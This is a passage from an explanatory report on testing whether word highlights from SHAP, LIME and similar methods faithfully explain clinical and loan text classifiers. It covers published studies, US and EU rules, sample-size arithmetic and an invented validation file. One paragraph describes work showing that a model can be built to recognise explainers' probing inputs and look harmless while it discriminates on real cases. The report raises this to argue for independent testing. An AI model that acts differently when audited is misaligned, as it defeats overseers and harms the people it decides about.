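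SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients each picked the five most important words in every report. The researchers then ran the classifier on those words alone, and on the report without them. For BERTje, the accuracy was:

| Text that remained | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five words | 89% | 76% | 69% |
| Everything except the five words | 87% | 75% | 73% |

The five words SHAP selected were almost enough for the classifier to label the report, but removing them lowered its performance by only three points because the rest of the report contained much the same information. These results show that the words could support the label, but not that the label depended on them. With so much overlapping evidence, a retrained model might well rely on other words. The researchers trained a new model for every report they tested but didn't compare different models'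 explanations of the same report.

Rietberg and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients failed to find the important words, but deleting the words it picked lowered BERTje's accuracy the most, which suggests the opposite. Accuracy can also understate the effect of a deletion, because a label that changes from wrong to right counts as an improvement even though the missing words clearly affected the model. Counting how many labels change, and comparing that with the number that change after deleting five random words, would give a clearer answer.

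The study also tested whether the explanations agreed with a radiologist, who sorted words into valid, perhaps valid and invalid reasons for each label. "MRI" was invalid, for example, because every report concerns an MRI scan. For BERTje, SHAP gave 56% of its importance to valid or perhaps valid words, 9% to invalid words and 35% to words the radiologist had never judged. Integrated gradients gave 28% to valid or perhaps valid words and 40% to invalid ones. SHAP agreed better with the radiologist, but the radiologist had compiled the lists partly by judging words that the explanation methods proposed.

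Even the expert's labels were uncertain. When the radiologist relabelled 51 reports, 13 answers changed, all on reports where early versions of the classifier had consistently disagreed with the original label. Some of a classifier's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels, and reading the highlights on reports where the two disagree could help a hospital find them.

BERTje later scored 92% on 120 new reports from the same hospital group, but 101 of them were about progression and none were about monitoring, so always answering "progression" would have scored 84%. The researchers did not test whether highlights improved anyone's decisions, though that omission matters less for a tool that only counts scans.

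### Phrases that predict a level of care

In Germany, the Medical Service assesses how much help people need before they receive long-term care benefits. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) used 72,680 applications from Berlin and Brandenburg to train and test a German medical BERT to predict the level of need from the assessors' written notes.

Many notes were too long for BERT. When the researchers cut them off at 512 tokens, the F1 score across the six levels was 55%, slightly below the 58% of a simple model based on words and short phrases. When BERT processed the whole text in overlapping segments, the score rose to 72%. A hospital that uses the standard cut-off for its own long notes could lose a similar amount of accuracy, and the highlights would not show the loss.

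Şerbetci and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked tokens one at a time. The F1 score fell fastest when layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the tokens, with integrated gradients a distant second. They then combined the explanations of many notes into lists of key phrases for the overall level and for six areas of life, such as mobility. One of the researchers judged the top 20 phrases in each list. With the better way of combining explanations, 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients and 86% of those from relevance propagation belonged to the right area.

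But when the researchers used the combined integrated-gradients ranking to remove tokens from 500 test notes, it did about as well as a random order. The ranking that a human judge scored highest therefore had no demonstrated connection to what the model used. An expert panel that only read the phrases would have missed this.

Highly ranked phrases, such as "short-term memory patchy" for cognitive skills, may also show how assessors describe a level of need rather than what causes it. Assessors write their notes partly to justify their decisions. The researchers left out notes about the outcome, but the remaining text comes from the same assessment. Such phrases still suit the study's purpose, which was to check the Medical Service's assessment criteria, and the researchers found no gap in the criteria. They reject automating the assessments. They did not test the explanations on decisions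 or compare them across retrained models, so another training run might produce different lists of phrases.

### Which trials are rigorous

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that helps a Canadian literature service select studies for clinicians. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the biomedical text encoder BioLinkBERT, predicts whether a study's methods are rigorous. The researchers asked whether the chatbot model GPT-4o could explain these predictions as well as SHAP and integrated gradients do.

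The sample of 200 studies had equal numbers from each tenth of the probability range, so it included more doubtful cases than usual. The classifier labeled 70.5% of the studies correctly, compared with 87.9% in ordinary validation.

GPT-4o could request predictions for any masked version of a text. It first masked every token singly, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten further rounds, and finally gave each token a score. In one version it saw only the tokens' positions, and in the other it saw the tokens too. The researchers measured how far masking moved the predicted probability in the direction that each explanation implied:

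| Explainer | Removal score | Correlation with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o, positions and tokens | 0.029 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's scores were close to useless, even though the first round had given it the effect of masking each token and it could have produced an occlusion explanation by copying those numbers. Instead, it treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to the service's criteria. It also cost about a dollar per study. Newer chatbots may do better, but a hospital should run the same test before accepting their explanations of an encoder.

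SHAP and integrated gradients often disagreed here too, despite their almost equal removal scores. Zhou and colleagues consider both suitable for deployment because of these scores and because the highlighted words, such as "randomized" and "blind", fit the service's criteria. They did not test whether readers choose better studies with the highlights.

They also explained only one of 630 models they had fine-tuned for an earlier study. They could have used the others to compare equally good models without further training.

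### Codes for diagnoses

Hospitals translate records into standard diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. One discharge summary can receive a dozen codes, so a useful explanation has to show separate evidence for each. In 2018, James Mullenbach and colleagues built a network with separate attention weights for every code and asked a physician to judge the passages it highlighted. Joakim Edin and colleagues compared the highlights of a RoBERTa-based coding model with evidence that professional coders had marked. Training the model to withstand small disturbances to its input made its highlights match the coders' evidence more closely.

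This kind of agreement is close to what a coder needs, as it is for a compliance officer, because the coder reads the highlighted passage and judges whether it supports the code. But an auditor who suspects that the model codes diabetes from a drug name alone needs a removal test.

### Validate the model or explain it?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known objection to explanations in medicine. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current methods are unlikely to provide justified trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. A clinician sees which part of the input mattered but has to guess how the model used it, and she may settle on a guess that makes the prediction seem reasonable. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, as a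 more direct safeguard. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing and monitoring a system for flaws and biases.

Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn against requiring explanations for black-box models. An explanation produced afterwards may leave users believing they understand a model that is as opaque as before. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", as reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

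Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept many of these concerns but argue that a hospital can demand both validation and explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial starts. Cinà and colleagues answer the common objection that doctors prescribe effective drugs whose mechanism nobody knows by pointing out that users of complex equipment have to recognise when it fails, which is why only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines. They compare misread explanations to misread *p*-values, which call for better training rather than an end to significance tests.

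They also argue that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning, so an explanation that highlights a kidney doesn't show that the model recognised one. But a clinician can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, because its meaning is clear.

Clinical text falls somewhere in between. "Pneumonia" has a clear meaning, but highlighting it in "no signs of pneumonia" doesn't show whether the model took "no" into account. Deleting "no" and rerunning the model would help to find out. The reply from Cinà and colleagues is therefore only partly convincing for encoders. It also assumes that clinicians use such information well, which experiments have not consistently found.

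Rizzo and colleagues take the strongest position in favour of explanations. They argue that nobody should deploy even the most accurate black-box model without an explanation mechanism, since it may have learned the wrong features. A sceptic can answer that validation at another hospital would expose many models that have. Suppose a classifier relies on the phrase "transferred to ward 7" because one hospital treats its sickest patients there. Its accuracy would fall at a hospital with different wards.

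But the developers would need more than the fall to know what to fix, and a removal test could show them. Validation at the first hospital also wouldn't predict what happens when ward 7 starts to treat other patients. Validation is the better evidence that a label is accurate enough to use, and the sceptics are right to put it first. Faithful explanations help show why a model fails and where it might fail next. Requiring that every clinician be shown an explanation, whether or not anyone has tested it, would serve neither purpose.

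### American rules on decision-support software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all the statutory criteria is "non-device" software, exempt from device regulation, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the rest as devices. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and replaced with a new version on January 29.

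One criterion bears directly on explanations. The software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (the statute, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy), so that she doesn't rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, the patients, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review also lists known limitations and patient-specific information.

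A feature attribution could supply some of the patient-specific information, but it would probably not be enough by itself. If a program recommends a drug because a published guideline advises it for this diagnosis, the clinician can read the guideline and check the diagnosis. But if an encoder flags a note as high risk and highlights "lives alone", she can check that the patient lives alone but can't work out how the model got from that to its prediction. Developers should therefore not assume that highlights take an encoder outside device law.

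The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis warning that needs a response within minutes is therefore more likely to count as a device than a flag for follow-up next week. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and the guidance does not address AI specifically. Software used to have to offer a list of treatment options to fall outside the device rules, but the FDA will no longer enforce those rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided it meets the other criteria.

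The exemption does not show that a program works. The FDA has not reviewed exempt software as a device, so hospitals that buy it have to examine the validation themselves.

### The European route

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has no similar exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. It covers software that the manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. It would normally cover a classifier of discharge notes, but probably not one that screens literature or counts scans for planners.

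Under the regulation's Rule 11, as adopted, software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Before a product in class IIa or above goes on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence, including a clinical evaluation that must support the manufacturer's claims for the product. A manufacturer that claims highlights help clinicians recognise wrong labels therefore needs evidence for this as well as for the accuracy of the labels. The rules also cover user training, which Cinà and colleagues regard as the main remedy for misread explanations. From August 2028, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in regulated products also apply.

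### Checklists and a scorecard

Reporting guidelines help a hospital see what a developer did. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of prediction models, including their data, patients and performance. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early use with real patients and how clinicians interact with the system. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials, whose reports should give the exact software version and any analysis of its errors. These guidelines don't set thresholds for acceptable results, and a study can follow them without testing whether its explanations are faithful.

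Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework for explanations themselves. They work at the FDA, but the paper does not represent its policy. Their scorecard describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, then reports four criteria. The framework is for medical images, and each test needs a different form for text:

| Criterion | Test for images | Equivalent for clinical notes |
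|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Change the radiation dose or rotate the image | Add typing errors, expand abbreviations or reorder sections |
| Plausibility | Compare the highlighted area with a marked lesion | Compare the highlights with passages that clinicians marked, including words such as "no" |
| Fidelity | Randomise the network's weights or hide the highlighted area | Replace the highlighted phrase with ordinary wording and compare the effect with that of other phrases |
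| Usefulness | Compare users with and without the explanation | Make the same comparison and count the facts that readers miss on unshaded pages |

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The highlighted areas changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The framework does not compare retrained models, so a hospital that updates its classifier every year would have to add that test. The framework also sets no thresholds, because the right ones depend on the task.

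A larger problem is that Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, and clinicians evaluate only the explanations that pass both tests. This saves clinicians' time but could discard the most valuable explanations. The paper describes a model that uses information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful explanation of this model would fail the plausibility test, so nobody would test its fidelity. For clinical notes, a hospital should test fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful explanation as a sign of a possible fault in the classifier.

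### From a flagged note to a home visit

Suppose a hospital's encoder estimates the risk that a patient will return within 30 days. It flags notes at a probability of 0.50 or above, and a nurse can then visit the patient at home. One invented note begins:

> Man, 82, treated for heart failure. Lives alone. Missed two clinic appointments. No signs of infection.

The classifier gives "high risk" a probability of 0.71 and highlights "Lives alone". On page four, beyond the part the encoder reads, someone has written that the patient's daughter will stay with him for six weeks.

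The hospital first needs to know how well a flag predicts that a patient will return. Suppose that, from the recent notes of 1,000 patients, the classifier flagged 200, of whom 80 returned, and that 70 of the other 800 also returned. A flagged patient's risk is 40%, compared with about 9% for the rest. The flag is informative, but a score of 0.71 overstates the risk if most flagged patients have similar scores, and the classifier misses almost half of the patients who return.

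Next, the hospital checks the highlight by running the model on altered notes:

| Version of the note | Probability of "high risk" |
|---|---|
| As written | 0.71 |
| "Lives alone" masked | 0.59 |
| "Lives alone" changed to "No one else at home" | 0.70 |
| "Lives alone" changed to "Lives with his daughter" | 0.52 |
| "Missed two" changed to "Attended all" | 0.60 |
| The daughter's stay added to the first page | 0.70 |

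The patient's living arrangements affect the model's score, however the note describes them. The missed appointments, which the screen did not highlight, affect it almost as much. But the daughter's stay hardly changes the score, even when it is included in the model's input, so the clinician has a relevant fact that the score leaves out.

She shouldn't use 0.52 instead, because that figure reflects patients whose notes describe a permanent arrangement, and a six-week stay may protect this patient less. He would be above the threshold even at 0.52, so the daughter's arrival is no reason to cancel the visit.

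The table also doesn't show whether a visit would help, because a nurse may not be able to reduce a high risk. The hospital needs a trial to find that out. If it randomly offered visits to half of 400 flagged patients, and 30% of those offered visits returned compared with 40% of the others, every ten visits offered would prevent about one return. This result would justify visiting flagged patients even if the hospital never displayed a highlight.

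The highlight may still lead to a better plan. Suppose it prompts the clinician to telephone, and she learns that the patient missed his appointments because he can no longer drive, and that his daughter doesn't know which tablets he takes. She arranges transport and asks the nurse to go through the tablets with both of them. She bases these decisions on the conversation and on medical knowledge about heart failure, and records those reasons instead of the highlighted phrase. To test whether highlights lead to better plans than a flag alone, the hospital could show them to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compare how many patients return in each group.

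## How much evidence is enough, and when should no explanation be shown?

Checking the furniture seller's refusal and the discharge note took about half a dozen altered texts each. A lender that sends thousands of letters must also know how often such checks fail and decide, before testing, how many failures it will accept.

### A test for each claim

The four claims need different tests, and each test needs something to compare the explanation with:

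| Claim | Test | What the explanation must beat | Result that should block the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| These words drove this model's output. | Replace the highlighted words and rerun the deployed model | Random sets of the same number of words | Random words do as well in too many texts, or the method misses a planted word that the model uses |
| Changing them would change the output. | Make a change the person could honestly make | A paraphrase that keeps the facts the same | The label survives the change, or the paraphrase reverses it |
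| They are good reasons in the case at hand. | Check the reasons against financial or medical records, and compare people's decisions with and without highlights | A prediction with an accurate confidence figure | The records contradict the reasons, or the highlights cause costlier errors than they prevent |
| Another equally good model would give the same reasons. | Retrain with new seeds and compare the explanations | Two runs of the explainer on one model | The reasons recur in too few of the retrained models |

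A failure blocks only the claim in its row. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging the results into one score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another.

When retrained models give different reasons, a validator should also test whether the models really differ, as Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) do in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two tables, one of house prices and one of wine data, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. If two models' explanations name different top features, each model should respond more to a change in its own top feature than to a change in the other's. With SHAP explanations, this held for only 24% of such pairs on the housing data and 34% on the wine data, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

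Spieker and colleagues conclude that the disagreement often comes from the explainer rather than the models. Their test shifts every feature by the same amount, which is not what SHAP measures, so they may have overestimated the problem. Still, the idea is easy to apply to text. If one copy of the lender's classifier highlights "seasonal" and another highlights "recently founded", the validator can reword each phrase in turn and run both copies.

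### What the published documents contain

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is the most detailed published list for feature attributions. Its first three items define the question by specifying the model and output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. The next four define the method, including what stands in for a missing word, how many samples the program draws and which seeds it uses. For the last three, which concern evidence, developers should report at least one sanity check (such as randomising the model's weights), at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that could apply.

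The checklist has no pass marks, and Sarpong and Commey call it a proposal, not an agreed standard. It also doesn't require retrained models, and they list the uncertainty that training adds to an explanation as an open problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its output, users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. The last principle supports withholding some explanations, but NIST did not quantify any of the four principles. NIST's separate AI risk management framework calls for evidence of validity and reliability before deployment. Mukundan and colleagues point out that this guidance is voluntary.

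The international standards document ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers ways of explaining machine-learning systems, and another, IEEE 7001, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Neither is specifically about highlighted words in a text.

The standard in the table above therefore combines published advice with inference:

| Part of the standard | Basis |
|---|---|
| Report the settings, a sanity check, faithfulness and stability | Sarpong and Commey's checklist |
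| Compare with random attributions and give margins of error | Spieker and colleagues' experiments |
| Write down the claim, fix the limits before testing and plan for failure | Mukundan and colleagues' proposal |
| Compare paraphrases, retrained text classifiers and people who see only the prediction | Inference from the experiments in earlier sections |
| Block a particular claim after a particular result | Inference, with no published standard behind it |

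### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a validator checks 60 randomly chosen letters and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 cases the limit is 4.9%, so the validator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one letter in 20 fails. A lower limit, or even one failure, requires many more cases:

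| Failures found | Cases needed for a limit of 5% | Cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The validator has to choose the number of cases in advance. If she keeps adding letters until the result looks good, the limits no longer hold.

The cases must also be independent. Explaining 60 letters with 20 retrained models produces 1,200 explanations, but from only 60 letters and 20 models. If the explanations of a letter show the same reason for all 20 models, the upper limit on the share of possible models that would yield a different reason is 14%. Only testing more models, not more letters, can lower that limit.

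An average can hide very bad individual cases. Working with business data, Văduva and colleagues scored the stability of explanations from 0 to 1. One model predicted which employees would leave with 87% accuracy, and its explanations had an average stability of 0.70, but the scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89. A validation file should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average, and give separate results for groups that might fare worse, such as applicants who write in a second language. The limit for each group depends on the number of cases in that group, not on the total.

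### A validation file for the lender's classifier

In this invented file, the lender wants to name one main factor in each refusal letter, advise applicants on when to reapply, and show highlights to its loan officers. The validator draws 300 recent refusals at random and fine-tunes 20 copies of the classifier with new seeds. She and the lender agree on the limits before she runs anything:

| Check | Limit | Result | Outcome |
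|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copies on past loans | Within 2 points of the deployed model's 86.0% | 85.1% to 86.7% | Pass |
| Refusals that most copies would approve | At most 5% | 6 of 300 (upper limit 3.9%) | Pass |
| Refusals in which random changes matter as much as the named factor | At most 10% | 12 of 300 (upper limit 6.4%) | Pass |
| Refusals that a paraphrase turns into approvals | At most 2% | 21 of 300 (upper limit 9.9%) | Fail |
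| Refusals with the same main factor in at least 16 of the 20 copies | At least 90%, for advice on reapplying | 183 of 300 (61%) | Fail |
| Wrong predictions that officers accept | No more with highlights than without | 58% against 45% | Fail |

Because of the paraphrase result, the lender can't use the classifier for automatic refusals in its present form. The validator finds that 19 of the 21 reversals had a refusal probability below 0.60. The lender could send applications below 0.60 to a loan officer and let the classifier refuse only the rest. But the validator chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so she has to test it on new cases. She draws another 300 refusals, all above 0.60, and finds one reversal. The upper limit on the reversal rate is now 1.6%, which passes.

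Mukundan and colleagues would call this evidence for a bounded use, and they argue that the restriction has to be part of the software and staff procedures. If the 0.60 rule appears only in a technical document, the program may go on refusing people at 0.50. They recommend that the institution reformulate or withdraw a claim that has no defensible meaning. If evidence is missing, it should collect more, narrow the use or hold off. If evidence contradicts the claim, it should suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

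The fifth check doesn't block the letters, because they only have to be true of the deployed model. It does block advice such as "apply again when your sales are steadier", because the next version of the classifier may give more weight to the age of the business. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether an action would be justified under every explanation consistent with the evidence. Refusing the loan passes that test if all the copies refuse it, but the advice fails even then.

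Forty officers each judged 50 past applications, ten of which had wrong predictions. Half of the officers saw highlights. That half accepted 116 of 200 wrong predictions, compared with 90 of 200 for the other half. Out of 800 correct predictions, they accepted only eight more than the other half did. The lender should not show officers the highlights, even though a removal test supports most of them.

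### What the tests cost

The computing cost depends mostly on the explanation method. Relevance propagation took Bogaert and colleagues four minutes for 1,000 articles, while KernelSHAP with 2,000 altered texts took Yang and colleagues 33.4 seconds for a single review. At those speeds, and at eight minutes to fine-tune each copy, the lender's file would take roughly this long:

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
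| Fine-tuning 20 copies | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Explaining 300 refusals with 21 models, relevance propagation | 25 minutes |
| The same with occlusion, 60 tokens per text | 2 hours |
| The same with KernelSHAP, 2,000 altered texts | 58 hours |
| Writing 300 paraphrases, 5 minutes each | 25 hours of staff time |
| The experiment with 40 officers, 4 minutes per application | 133 hours of staff time |

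These are only rough estimates, because the two research groups used different hardware and texts. A second KernelSHAP run, to measure how much its explanations vary between runs, brings the total to almost five days on one processor. A single run with a larger sample of 8,000 altered texts would take nine days. The validator could save time by running KernelSHAP on all 21 models for only 60 of the refusals, which takes about 12 hours, and on the deployed model alone for the rest.

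The experiment with officers takes more resources than anything else in the file, and it produced the result that kept highlights off their screens.

### Who sets the limits

Some researchers have proposed minimum scores. Văduva and colleagues label stability scores above 0.8 as high credibility, but they don't derive that number from the harm an unstable explanation could cause. They also apply it inconsistently, calling one model's explanations unreliable even though it scored 0.816.

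A pass mark set for one measure also means little for another. Văduva and colleagues tested explanations on the German Credit data, where the same type of model scored 0.97 with SHAP and 0.79 with LIME, so the choice of explainer determined whether it passed. Another type of model averaged 0.92 on their measure and 0.31 on an older one that reflects the worst change in an explanation. Faithfulness scores have the same problem, because the best possible score differs from model to model.

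These differences help explain why there is no agreed pass mark. Mukundan and colleagues argue there can't be a universal one, even for accuracy. The assessor has to justify the evidence required by considering the claim, how severe the errors are and who suffers them, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the alternatives are. They recommend drawing on experts in the field and people who know how the decisions affect those subject to them.

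A limit should follow from the harm an institution is prepared to defend. Suppose the lender sends 10,000 refusals a year and decides that no more than 100 of them, or 1%, may depend on wording and go uncorrected. If *t* is this tolerable rate and an independent review catches a share *c* of the failures, the permissible failure rate is

*p* = *t* / (1 − *c*)

If a review catches half of the failures, the limit is 2%, the figure in the validation file. Without a review, it is 1%. The lender can measure *c* by adding letters with known faults to the reviewers' work and counting how many they find. It should not rely on reviewers who see the highlights first, because the highlights may persuade them.

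Whether a mistake can be reversed matters in a similar way. An investment firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, usually at a limited loss, so it might accept one in ten explanations failing. A hospital that fails to visit a patient can't correct the mistake once the patient has returned in an ambulance, so it should require a much lower failure rate or have a nurse read the unflagged notes as well.

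Developers should not set the limits they have to meet. Mukundan and colleagues want independent assessors when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed or the institution has an interest in a favourable result. They also say that a model's supplier should provide evidence of the model's general abilities and limitations, while the institution that uses it must show that the evidence applies to its own cases.

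An independent assessor should also choose her own tests. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can train a model that discriminates on real data but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. The model detects the unnatural inputs that these methods create and behaves differently on them. Test applications rewritten in ordinary language are harder for such a model to tell from real ones.

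### When to show no explanation

An institution should withhold a highlight if the method has failed its removal tests on similar texts, or if the highlight fails the quick check on the current text. The screen can then display a message that no reliable explanation is available.

A faithful highlight should also be withheld from people who make worse decisions with it, like the loan officers in the file. Auditors looking for faults in the classifier may still need it.

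The best replacement for an explanation is often a prediction with a tested error rate. A hospital's screen might show that 80 of 200 similar flagged patients returned within 30 days. A clinician can weigh that figure against what she knows about the patient, and the hospital can check it against later records. The 95% confidence interval around this 40% rate runs from about 33% to 47%, which is precise enough to help her plan a visit. But because the figure is an average, it doesn't help her recognise which patients the model has misjudged.

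Withholding the explanation doesn't solve the problem when the person affected has a right to reasons. If a lender can't establish why its classifier refused an applicant, it has to stop using the classifier for refusals or choose a model whose refusals it can explain accurately.

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case for replacing black-box models with interpretable ones. She argues that an explanation that matched a model on every input could replace the model. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is sometimes wrong, and users may not know when. She also argues that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models need not be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. Where many models are about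 equally accurate, she expects some to be simple.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. She also proposes a weaker rule, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

Her argument about imperfect explanations applies best to methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. A removal test instead runs the deployed model itself on a changed text and reports the output. The statement that rewording "seasonal" lowers the refusal probability from 0.62 to 0.48 is therefore true of that model. It falls far short of a full account of the model, but a refusal letter may not need one.

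Rudin's rule helps less when the interpretable model is clearly less accurate, as in the French news study. The stable feature-based model there got 111 of 1,000 articles wrong, while CamemBERT models that matched each other in accuracy got about 40 to 50 wrong. If a lender faced a similar gap, choosing the interpretable model for its stable reasons would more than double the lender's wrong decisions, which would be hard to defend to the extra applicants it wrongly refused.

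Bogaert and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by using explanations to improve the simple model. They collected the words that were among the hundred most important for at least five of ten CamemBERT models, then turned patterns in those words into nine new features, such as the share of verbs that introduce quotations. Accuracy on the *Le Soir* articles rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, still about ten points below the best CamemBERT model. On the original broadcaster's articles it rose only to 89.6%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The *Le Soir* result is the fairer one because the researchers had taken the words from the broadcaster's test articles.

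Unstable explanations can therefore still give people ideas for a model they can check. But the way a simple model is displayed can still be unfaithful to it. Two of the original 19 features, average word length and variety of vocabulary, describe the whole article, so shading individual words can't represent them.

People may also fail to notice an interpretable model's mistakes. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments on predicting apartment prices. Participants who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs. But they were worse at noticing its large errors, possibly because they had more information to take in. Studies of interpretable models therefore need a comparison group that sees only the predictions, as studies of encoders with highlighted text do.

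A concept bottleneck keeps the encoder but makes the last step interpretable. As Madsen and colleagues describe the design, which dates from 2020, one part of the network scores concepts that people have named, and a second part computes the label from those scores alone. For the furniture seller, an invented version might score her application from 0 to 1 on three concepts:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution to "refuse" |
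|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Established business | 0.1 | −1.2 | −0.12 |
| Savings | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 |

With a starting value of 1.5, the total is 0.70, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 0.67. The contributions are exact, and they fit the scorecard American lenders already use to choose principal reasons. A loan officer can also check each score against the application without understanding the encoder. For example, she could see that a score of 0.1 for savings would be wrong for someone with six months' rent in the bank.

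But the step from text to concepts is still a black box. The score for "established business" might partly reflect the applicant's postcode, and a validator would have to substitute other postcodes to find out. The lender also needs people to label the concepts in its training examples, and a fact that fits none of the concepts can't affect the decision.

Madsen and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, which uses more than 33,000 concepts. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. These are the developers' own results for a model that generates text. The results make interpretable encoders look more promising, but they don't show that one would match RoBERTa on loan applications.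 Steerling-8B also has a component for information that its named concepts don't cover, so a list of concepts may be an incomplete explanation.

A lender can follow Rudin's weaker rule with little effort. For the French articles, computing the features took 15 minutes and training the simple model took half a second. The validation file should include the accuracy of such a model and, if the lender can obtain the labels, of a concept bottleneck. If either model's accuracy is within two points of the ordinary encoder's, which is the margin the lender in this case has already accepted between retrained copies, the lender has no good reason to deploy the encoder.

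### What to repeat after a change

A validation file describes a particular model, explainer, set of cases and group of users. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to specify in advance which changes require new validation and who can suspend the system. For a text classifier, the main ones are:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data | Accuracy, the removal and paraphrase tests, and any advice based on the old model |
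| New training data or a new kind of applicant or patient | All of the above, plus the error rates, the comparison with outside records and a new set of retrained copies |
| A new explainer, replacement token or number of samples | The removal tests, repeated runs and the comparison between retrained copies |
| A new display or a new role for the staff | The experiment with users |

A new explainer leaves the labels unchanged, so the lender doesn't have to measure accuracy again. But if the new highlights look different, for example because they now cover whole sentences, the lender has to repeat the experiment with users. Small software updates can alter a tokenizer or a default setting without anyone noticing, so the lender should store 100 texts with their outputs and explanations, and rerun the texts after every update.

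Conditions can also change while the system stays the same, as when applicants learn which phrases succeed or a hospital introduces a new template for its notes. The lender could check 60 new letters each month to detect this. If the failure rate had risen to 10%, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one failure, but at 2% the chance is only 70%. The lender would do better to investigate after one failure and suspend the classifier after three, because suspending it after one would be triggered in 45% of months even at a failure rate of 1%. The investigator should also look at which letters failed, since three failures among applicants from one trade may have a common cause that also affected earlier refusals.
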